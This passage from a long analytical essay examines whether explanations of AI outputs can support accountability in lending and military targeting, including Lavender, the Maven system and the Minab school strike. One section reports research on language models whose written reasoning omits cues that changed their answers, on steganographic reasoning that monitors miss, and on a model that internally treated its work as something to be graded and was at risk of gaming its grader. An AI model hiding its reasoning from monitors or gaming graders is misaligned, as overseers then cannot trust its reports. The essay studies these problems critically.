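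They recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The disagreement shows that the result depended on arbitrary choices made in training, though 30% is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. The second kind is an error in her data that would reverse the decision once corrected. The third is relevant information that the model didn't use, such as the drafts of an essay by a student accused of cheating.

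Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about the decision-maker's own standards, but a single counterfactual can be strong evidence in these disputes. If changing only Kenji's race would have changed the result, he has good grounds to demand a review, however accurate the model is. But for errors in the data, the simplest remedy is to show people their records. The owner of the building with the outdated listing would learn more from the database entry than from any explanation of the score.

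### Discrimination that no explanation mentions

A counterfactual can reveal discrimination, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, compared the output of these methods with the definitions in EU non-discrimination law. They concluded that the methods cannot guarantee the insights they produce and should not be the sole means of ensuring fair outcomes.

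EU law also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Imagine a lender whose model uses postcodes but not ethnicity. It refuses 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% from another. Each refused applicant receives a faithful explanation that mentions their postcode. Because ethnicity is not an input, nobody can change an applicant's ethnicity and rerun the model. To discover the disparity, an examiner has to compare decisions across the two groups, and a court must then decide whether the lender can justify using postcodes.

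Comparing groups is not enough either. Huang and Grote note that a model might treat two groups equally on average and still reject one person because of race. An examiner therefore needs both the group figures and the ability to test individual cases, and a provider who offers only explanations supplies neither.

### Who gets the blame

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can also draw blame away from a system's designers. People tend to blame those who act for bad reasons, so a program that seems to give reasons may look like a suitable target. A counterfactual explanation can shift blame to the person it concerns. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $5,000 less debt, the refusal starts to look like her fault, even if the model was wrong. People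 may also blame the system's users, who are closest to the harmful decision.

The argument draws on earlier experiments, including one in which people blamed a bail algorithm about as much as a human judge. Those experiments did not test whether adding an explanation increases the blame, so the claim that it does remains a hypothesis. Lima and colleagues prefer interpretable models, records of human choices at every stage, and binding regulation, though they do not reject explanations altogether.

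The toy example illustrates the hypothesis. If the officer's screen had displayed "main factor: database listing", a board of inquiry might ask why the officer did not check the listing. The question is fair if the screen also showed the date of the entry and the officer had time to look. Otherwise, the explanation would have made the officer appear better informed than they were, and drawn attention away from the clerks who kept the database and the committee that set the threshold.

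### When an army provides the explanation

The premises fit war better than lending. After a mistaken strike, the state that fired has the model and the data, can classify both, and may face a criminal inquiry or claims for compensation. The victims usually have no access to the model or the data.

The building with the out-of-date listing had no recent vehicles and scored 0.7. If the army calculates SHAP values using a building with no listing and no recent vehicles as the reference, the listing gets 0.60 and the lack of vehicles gets 0. If it instead uses its existing target file, where most buildings are listed, the listing gets 0.06 and the lack of vehicles gets −0.02. Both calculations are correct. An army that published only the second could truthfully say that no factor had much effect on the score compared with its usual targets. The family would not learn that the building would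 not have been flagged without the listing.

The safeguards that help a loan applicant are much weaker in war. No international regulator can impose a method of explanation on an army, and courts often refuse to review strikes. Letting the public query the model would be dangerous, because an enemy could learn which buildings the army would not flag. Some secrecy is therefore justified, and armies have a stronger case for it than most banks do.

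Interests are less opposed inside the army. Commanders want to find other out-of-date listings before the next strikes, and a good explanation could help them. But the contractor that sold the software and the officer who approved the strike might each prefer a different account of what went wrong. A board of inquiry would do better to have its own experts run the model than to accept an explanation from either. Armies may not choose to do this. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, predicts that they will favour voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of a system without fully addressing accountability. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) lists political resistance to accountability and the opacity of the systems among the forces that undermine human oversight of targeting.

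### The double black box

Deeks, who wanted judges to develop the law on explanations, uses the term "double black box" for secrecy added to opacity. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, national security decisions are one black box, because classification hides them from the public and makes oversight difficult even for legislators. An opaque model inside that process is a second. According to Jotwell, Deeks had already applied the idea to the military in *Predicting Enemies*, which urged the armed forces to practise "strategic transparency" about their algorithms.

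Government secrecy and the model's opacity each make the other harder to overcome. An independent scientist might know how to test a model but have no security clearance, while a legislator on an intelligence committee might have clearance but not know what to test. An agency could give that legislator a post-hoc explanation, but the agency would have chosen it, so the legislator would be in much the same position as a loan applicant whose lender chooses the explanation.

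*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Deeks's 2025 book, describes the practical consequences in the United States. After a drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If a model contributed to the error, they would also have to work out which developer, contractor or user was responsible, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to contractors. Government lawyers may be unable to trace a contractor's training data or tell whether it was obtained unlawfully. Officials have misunderstood even simpler systems that involved no machine learning. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once gave a surveillance court a wrong account of how the government's own surveillance tools worked.

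Deeks proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the covert action statute, and require agencies to report on their use of such AI. Foreign allies and technology companies could apply further pressure. Patel (2025), who directs a national security programme at the Brennan Center, doubts parts of this proposal in a review, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. Reporting rules for covert action assume separate operations that an agency can list, whereas software that supports commanders may run all day. Companies that sell AI to the government are also unlikely to restrain it.

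Patel puts more weight on independent overseers with access to classified information, and on reviews that force agencies to release what they safely can. Congress set a precedent for such releases when it required the government to review important surveillance-court opinions for declassification, and the public learned from the redacted versions how some secret programmes worked. An overseer with clearance, technical staff and the right to run the model could test an army's explanation without revealing the model to an enemy, but the family of the people killed would still have to rely on that overseer's word.

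## Reasons written by language models, and evidence from inside them

A language model will give reasons for almost any output when asked. It writes them in ordinary sentences, which answers one common complaint about post-hoc explanations, that people need an expert to interpret a chart of feature attributions. But a model can write a convincing reason that played no part in producing its output. Armed forces now use language models in targeting, so boards of inquiry may well receive such reasons as evidence.

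### Claude and Grok in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is a US military platform, built by Palantir, that combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the platform in late 2024. With the combined system, commanders can produce lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and get new lists from damage reports within minutes.

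It is less clear how much of this work a language model does. The best evidence is a sworn declaration from June 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer. He made it in a case about gas turbines that power the data centres of xAI, which makes the language model Grok. According to Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, Stanley said the department uses Grok in Maven for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment", but did not explain how operators used it in combat.

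Terrill also reports that Grok helped US forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in four days. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes a sentence that credits Maven as a whole, although Stanley called the result a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible. Spill notes that the declaration gives no specific dates for the use of the technology.

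The missing dates matter because the department was changing suppliers. On 27 February 2026, the day before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The company had refused to lift its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Space War reports that the government had to acknowledge in March that it was still using Claude in the war. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that his service would not use Claude in Maven. An inquiry into a strike from those weeks would first have to establish whether Claude, Grok or neither generated the text the officer read.

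In October, xAI told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). This claim is weaker evidence than Stanley's declaration because xAI made it in a brief and wanted the turbine lawsuit paused.

The evidence about the department's general use of Claude is firmer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, lists facts that neither side disputed. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the department has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other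 "black box" model. Under an agreement announced in August 2025, Anthropic also offers Claude Gov to the judiciary, though this doesn't show that any judge has used it.

### Text written before and after the answer

Suppose the army replaces the toy table of scores with a language model. The model reads the out-of-date database entry, a drone report and an informant's note, and recommends striking the building. Two kinds of text might serve as reasons for the recommendation.

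The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. It can affect the answer because the model uses it as input. An explanation requested after the answer cannot have affected it. If a board of inquiry asks for one weeks later, the model writes new text based on whatever records the board supplies.

The chain of thought therefore has a better claim to be faithful, but it can still be misleading. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this can happen, each of which needs its own test:

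- *Rationalisation.* The prompt has already determined the answer, and the text merely argues for it. Researchers test for this by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.
- *Scaffolding.* The model needs to write something in order to reach the answer, but the words do not describe the computation. Researchers alter the text and check whether the answers get worse as expected.
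- *Steganography.* The choice or order of words carries information that a human reader cannot see. Researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and check whether performance drops.

Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests. Most of the evidence comes from tests that add cues.

### Adding a cue and looking for it in the reasons

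The experiment usually has three steps:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to A, they check whether its written reasons mention the remark.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasons mention the cue. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 and found that language models followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them in their chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two models trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains were longer on average, so detail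 was not a sign of faithfulness. A model rewarded during training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on twelve models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Individual models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it influenced. A model's family and training method predicted how often it mentioned the hint better than its size did.

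How often models mention a cue that changed their answer also depends on the kind of cue. They mentioned the user's opinion in 53.9% of such cases, but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Both cues could easily occur in targeting. An analyst might write "we think this is a command post" at the top of a file, or the file might still contain yesterday's recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) adds that where and how a cue appears also matters.

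These percentages are less exact than they look because they depend on a judgment about what counts as mentioning a hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A court should therefore give little weight to a small difference between two models.

Young also searched for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword can appear without any statement that the hint mattered, and final answers may be shorter, so the gap probably overstates the difference in how often the two contain such a statement. But an officer who saw only the final answer would often have seen no sign of the hint.

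### The newest models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar tests on a much stronger model, released that September. A second model read Astra's chain of thought and judged whether a cue had influenced the answer. In two sets of tasks, one of them health questions that included the patient's opinion, cues shifted the answers while the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's chains of thought revealed less about the patient's opinion than its predecessor's did, but its final answers cited that opinion more often. In Young's models, the chain of thought revealed a cue's influence more often than the final answer did. An army that wants to investigate later should therefore keep both the chain of thought and the final answer.

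OpenAI attributes most of the overall decline to shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty. Astra also has less need to write out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that, without any chain of thought, Astra can solve maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor.

A chain of thought is most informative when the model could not have reached its answer without writing the steps down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found evidence of this in eleven models, using hints that the models had to decode before following. The experiments covered only simple hints, and nobody had told the models to conceal anything. The paper warns that the effect might not last if developers trained a model against a program that reads its reasoning. A model needs almost no reasoning to follow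 a database entry marked "military", so the effect may offer little protection for targeting recommendations.

A board of inquiry that has the model can avoid relying on the model's written reasons. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, investigators would run the file many times with the listing and many times without it. Suppose the model recommends a strike in 90 of 100 runs with the listing and 20 of 100 without it. If those rates are accurate, at least 70 of the 90 recommendations depended on the listing, whatever reasons the model gave. This is strong evidence about how the model treated the file, but it can't prove that the recommendation on the night depended on the listing.

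### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Explanations given on request do better on a less demanding test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will treat similar cases. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, for instance whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

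(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation removes a quarter of the errors and scores 25%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's account of its own output contains some information that another model would not have.

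But about 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving and killing four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Such explanations could give a commander a rough idea of how a model treats listed buildings. But a board of inquiry has to explain a decision about one building, and it can't tell from the wording whether the explanation it received is misleading. The models in this study are also older than Astra, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

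### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the computation itself, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to something a person can name. To investigate the building, they might proceed as follows:

1. They find a pattern that appears when a file mentions a military listing and is absent from otherwise similar files.
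2. They trace which later patterns it affects, and whether these lead to the recommendation.
3. They suppress the pattern, run the model again, and see whether the recommendation changes.
4. They suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength to check that any disturbance of that size would not have had the same effect.

The third step is needed to test a causal claim, because a pattern can accompany a recommendation without contributing to it. If suppressing the listing pattern reverses the recommendation, but only vehicle movements appear in the chain of thought, investigators have good evidence that the stated reason was incomplete.

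For a listing, it would be simpler to delete the entry from the file and rerun the model. Internal evidence is more useful for influences that nobody can delete from the input. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, summarised by Digital Applied (2026), gives an example. Anthropic used interpretability tools on training episodes in coding environments where the model had a high risk of gaming its grader. In about 24% of the episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating its work as something to be graded, but the model's written text almost never mentioned this.

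The finding is limited to coding tasks with a high risk of this behaviour, and the effect was on how the model presented its work, for example with extra hedging, rather than on the code. In real deployment, the rate fell to about 3%. Still, the finding shows that people who read only the text can miss something that affected it.

Finding a pattern that a person can name is far from enough to explain why a network recommended a strike. A recommendation depends on very many patterns acting together, and a readable label for each one doesn't show how they combined.

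### What an inquiry could rely on today

Neither kind of evidence passes all five tests for an explanation. A chain of thought may be faithful, but nobody can tell by reading it. Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by intervening inside the network, but only for the influences they thought to look for.

Written reasons can at least address the legal question. A model can write a page on whether the building was a military objective, and a lawyer can check the argument against the evidence, whatever produced it. If the argument is sound, it may help to justify the strike, but it doesn't show that the officer had considered it. Evidence from inside the model can answer only causal questions. Neither covers the whole chain of decisions, because the clerk who left the listing in place and the officer who approved the strike are outside the model.

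If the officer's screen displayed the model's chain of thought, a saved copy is direct evidence of what the officer could have read that night, which an explanation requested later is not. Evidence from inside the model usually shows something nobody knew at the time, so it has little bearing on the officer's guilt, but it could help the army prevent the next mistake.

A court could accept saved text today as a record of what a system produced, but it would be unwise to accept it as proof of why. Published rates of faithfulness vary too much between models and cues, and come mostly from tests with exam questions and simple hints, so an expert could not say how often a targeting model's stated reasons are faithful. An intervention inside the network is better evidence against a stated reason, especially if repeated runs with altered inputs support the same conclusion. The expert would still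 have to persuade the court that the pattern of activity inside the network was labelled correctly.

An opponent needs unusual access to check any of this. Many developers show ordinary users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the model's architecture. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI.

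Military use adds another difficulty. Anthropic's researchers know how to read Claude's internals, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts and outputs, which the department holds. An inquiry would need people with security clearance who could combine that expertise with the department's records, including interpretability specialists and somebody who understands targeting.

Investigators would also need the exact model version, its settings, and everything it had read, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents. If the army has since replaced Claude with Grok and nobody has kept a working copy of the old version, they can still read the old reasons but can no longer test them.

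## Whether operators need explanations or tested reliability

An investigator can rerun the model and examine its internals months after a strike, but the officer who approves or refuses the strike has to verify the target the model flagged, perhaps within a few minutes. An explanation of the flag might help the officer verify the target, but knowing how often such flags have been right might be more useful.

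### Wood's case

Wood thinks explanations help the people who design and repair a weapon far more than they help the soldiers who use it, and wants armies to put more effort into training soldiers with the particular system they will use.

Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and soldiers who use them need to know when they work and when they don't, but don't need to be able to repair or design them. Other weapons use opaque models where a mistake is unlikely to hurt a civilian. For example, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, has tested AI pilots that outperformed people in several aspects of simulated dogfights. The AI pilots' decisions are almost certainly partly opaque, but Wood sees little chance of a targeting mistake in a fight between jets.

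If an opaque weapon operates without live supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations while it acts. The army can't usefully read them beforehand, because it doesn't know the angle, light or temperature at which the weapon will encounter each object. A list of every possible reason for the weapon's decisions would be too long to use, and a shorter list might omit the reason that mattered.

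When a person supervises the weapon, Wood argues, an explanation short enough to read in combat omits many of the factors behind the output, possibly including the one the model got wrong. A full explanation takes too long to read and may require a computer scientist to understand it. Soldiers who have seen a system perform well may also come to treat its explanations as justifications, and so fail to notice a bad one.

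Wood also worries about how explanations will affect training. Commanders might assume that a soldier trained on one explainable system can switch to another, or that anyone who reads the explanations carefully can operate such a system. Explainability could then become a "check box" that gets a system approved even though nobody knows its quirks. Wood gives no example of an army doing this, and a good test score could become a check box just as easily.

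The dilemma is a real risk, but short explanations sometimes work. The officer in the toy example could have read "Listed two years ago, no vehicles seen" in about two seconds and understood what was wrong with the flag. That explanation works because the model has only two inputs and someone chose to display the date. With thousands of inputs, nobody could be sure that a short explanation included the one that mattered.

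### Dogs and their handlers

Wood compares an opaque AI system to a combat assault dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind but usually knows what it will do, including when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may be better than the handler at explaining what drives dogs but worse at predicting what this one will do.

Wood's dog, Buddy, has six kinds of sniffing, and each calls for a different response. One kind means Buddy knows there is food nearby, and he has to go on the leash at once because some human food is poisonous to dogs. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know Buddy's other kinds of sniffing well enough to compare.

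Operators need to know how a system would respond to a given situation, even if they can't predict which situations it will meet. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel 2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on the predictability and understandability of military AI, gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The operators don't know what the drone will find, so they can't know exactly what it will do. Wood quotes this example and replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels.

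The comparison with dogs is weaker for decision-support systems, because a handler soon sees whether the dog was right. An officer who approves a strike on a building may never learn whether it was in military use. Using the software for a long time might therefore teach the officer how it usually behaves but not when it is wrong. Software can also change suddenly, and a soldier who had learned how Claude behaved in Maven could not count on Grok behaving the same way.

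Wood's example of bad teaming is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing the 290 people aboard. Wood attributes the disaster to poor communication, a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write instead that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Wood and Kahn et al. disagree about whether the crew trusted Aegis too much or too little, but none of them blames a lack of explanations.

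### Judging a recommendation

Holland Michel describes a widely held view that AI should do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons. Wood thinks that operators can often manage with the first of these. Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law requires a commander to make an honest and reasonable judgement on the facts available.
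2. To verify a target, the commander must check the information that makes it a target.
3. A commander who uses an opaque model gets its conclusion without knowing what information led to it or how the model weighed that information.
4. The commander therefore can't properly exercise the judgement the law requires.

The third step combines two problems that have different solutions. An army can show the officer the database entry, the photographs and the intercepted call without explaining how the model weighed them. If the photographs show children's clothes drying in the courtyard, the officer can question the flag without knowing anything about the neural network. Even a perfect account of how the model weighed the evidence would not establish that soldiers were in the building. For the duty to verify a target, the argument therefore supports showing the evidence more than explaining the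 computation.

How software weighs factors matters more when it recommends a strike by balancing civilian harm against military advantage. Sullivan points out that military advantage shifts with the wider campaign, and quotes Germany's position that "no abstract calculations" of it are possible. An officer who accepts such a recommendation without seeing the weights is accepting someone else's judgement of how many civilian deaths the target would justify.

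Kwik and van Engers argue in *Performance or Explainability* (2023) that the law of armed conflict sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that once a system meets both minimums, performance should take priority.

Suppose a model must be at least 85% accurate and display its main inputs, and an army has three models to choose from. The first is 94% accurate but shows no reasons, the second is 91% accurate and shows its main inputs, and the third is 88% accurate and fully readable. The army must reject the first and should choose the second.

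This is a sensible order of priorities, but the law gives no figure for either minimum. Someone who agrees with Wood could accept the rule and set the minimum explainability for operators close to zero, while someone who agrees with Sullivan could set it high enough to exclude most neural networks. The rule also matters less if a readable model is nearly as accurate as an opaque one, which is often the case for tables of data but seldom for images.

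### What a reliability figure leaves out

An army that relies on testing needs to test enough cases of each relevant kind. If it tests a model on 300 buildings and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, provided that future buildings resemble those in the test. But if only ten of the 300 had out-of-date listings, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate for such buildings is below about 26%.

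An average can also mislead an officer about the case at hand. In the toy model, three in ten flags are wrong for buildings with a listing and no vehicles, but one in ten for buildings with both. The officer has to see the inputs to know which figure applies. The kind of conditional prediction Wood recommends therefore requires some of the information an explanation would contain, but not an account of how the model works.

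Test results may not carry over to the battlefield. UNIDIR warned, when announcing a later report by Holland Michel, that autonomous systems will have failures that are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, so the battlefield has become a testing ground. Where this is true, the choice between explanations and tested reliability is only partly real, because the operator has no good reliability figure.

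High reliability can worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct flags may not look closely at the next one.

### What experiments have found

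DARPA began a research programme on explainable AI in 2016. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation, reports that its user studies had 12,700 participants, of whom researchers supervised about 1,900 and the rest worked through the experiments on their own. The main findings give each side something:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help.
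- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

The third finding is the best evidence here against Wood, because an operator most needs help when the AI is wrong. The fourth supports Wood's worry about combat. Turek doesn't say how large the effects are, and the first finding is about what people like, which may have little to do with how well they decide.

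Two projects in the programme are more directly relevant to Wood's argument. In one, researchers used an explanation technique to check whether an image classifier was using the right parts of a picture, and its accuracy in identifying types of aircraft rose from 87.5% to 88.9%. Wood expects developers to benefit from explanations in this way. In the other, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition, which suggests that explanations can help people predict a system's output. Turek gives no result for radiologists who saw no examples, so it isn't clear how much the examples helped.

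Mohan (2022, *Managing Expectations*) concludes from DARPA's finding about mental effort that operators need training to understand explanations. If so, explanations cannot replace the training that Wood wants. A National Intelligence University monograph (2023) found that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI agents whose recommendations were easier to explain. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

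Explanations can also increase reliance on wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs reduce automation bias best when they prompt people to check the output independently. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. This finding is close to Wood's dilemma, but it allows that explanations between the two extremes may work.

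The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task tested claims about reliability, not explanations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft with partly hidden features, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they could change their answer.

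People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

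Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups.

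Training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained, however, after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of automated advice. The figure is doubtful because the number of trials in the calculation matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

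The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas the public made almost no distinction. This suggests that trained people pay attention to testing, which is encouraging for those who would rely on it. But the advice was randomly right or wrong regardless of the description, so the experiment doesn't show that paying attention to test results improves decisions.

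*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closest to real targeting. Its two experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a military decision-support system. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. A reader's comment below the abstract describes the explanations as three items of source data. If that is right, participants saw the evidence for a recommendation but not how the model computed it.

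These results count against the common fear that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends, but they don't establish that explanations prevent wrongful strikes. Less aversion to the recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. The participants also knew that nobody would die and that researchers were watching. Neither this experiment nor the one at West Point compared how many mistakes soldiers made when they received wrong advice with and without an explanation. That comparison would do most to settle the dispute.

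### Lavender

Reports from the war in Gaza describe behaviour very different from that in these experiments. In an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identified only by initials. According to the passage in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence, and one source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male.

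The army disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says the system's output is only advisory and people make the key targeting decisions. The army also described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE likewise maintains that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

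Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later reporting by The Washington Post and argue that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, an inquiry should focus on whoever set that level, as it would on the committee that chose 0.6 in the toy example.

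The army's statement that a person decides and the source's claim that each target takes 20 seconds could both be true. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted on Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. At 20 seconds each, one officer working eight-hour days could approve them all in 26 days. Abraham also reported an error rate of about 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because of his name or an innocent connection to a militant.

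If the report is accurate, Lavender is a hard case for both sides. As Wood would expect, an explanation would have been little use to someone with 20 seconds and no duty to read it. But tested reliability didn't protect people either. According to Abraham, the army approved general use of the system after officers checked a sample of several hundred targets and found about 90% of them correct. An officer couldn't tell from that figure whether the man on the screen was among the other 10%. To judge that, the officer needed the underlying intelligence and enough time to examine it, as well as permission to reject the target.

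Even careful reviewers might not be enough. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because time is short and the decision is often irreversible. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) draws attention to how people respond to recommendations and also to scale, because these systems let armies find and attack many more lawful targets. If officers wrongly approve one target in a hundred, increasing the number of targets from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 100.

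### What a handler could tell a board of inquiry

Wood's argument concerns what soldiers need while using a system. An account is still needed after a strike, and relying on knowledge of the kind Wood describes makes it harder to give in one respect. Wood says that handlers know things about their dogs that they can't put into words. An officer might know a targeting system in the same way, and tell a board of inquiry, "I had worked with it for a year and the flag looked right." This could be honest and correct, but the board couldn't check it without a record of which earlier flags the officer had accepted or rejected and how they turned out.

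Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and design their systems to avoid striking the wrong target, even if that means missing some real targets. This is reasonable when advising an army on what to buy, but a board of inquiry can't assume good faith, because the board may have to decide whether people acted in good faith.

Wood thinks it reasonable to hold handlers responsible for mistakes. To do that fairly, the board would need to know what warning signs the handler could have seen. For a weapon that operates without supervision, the stored data may be the only evidence of what it detected before it fired. Recording this information can therefore be worthwhile even though nobody can read an explanation during the mission, because investigators could use it to produce one later.

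## Records of the decision and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American military records still listed the site as a naval facility. The officer in the toy example made nearly the same mistake by approving a strike based on an out-of-date listing. The public knows about the causes of the Minab strike from reports about databases, an analyst's note and ignored alerts, not from an explanation of a model's output.

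### From naval base to school

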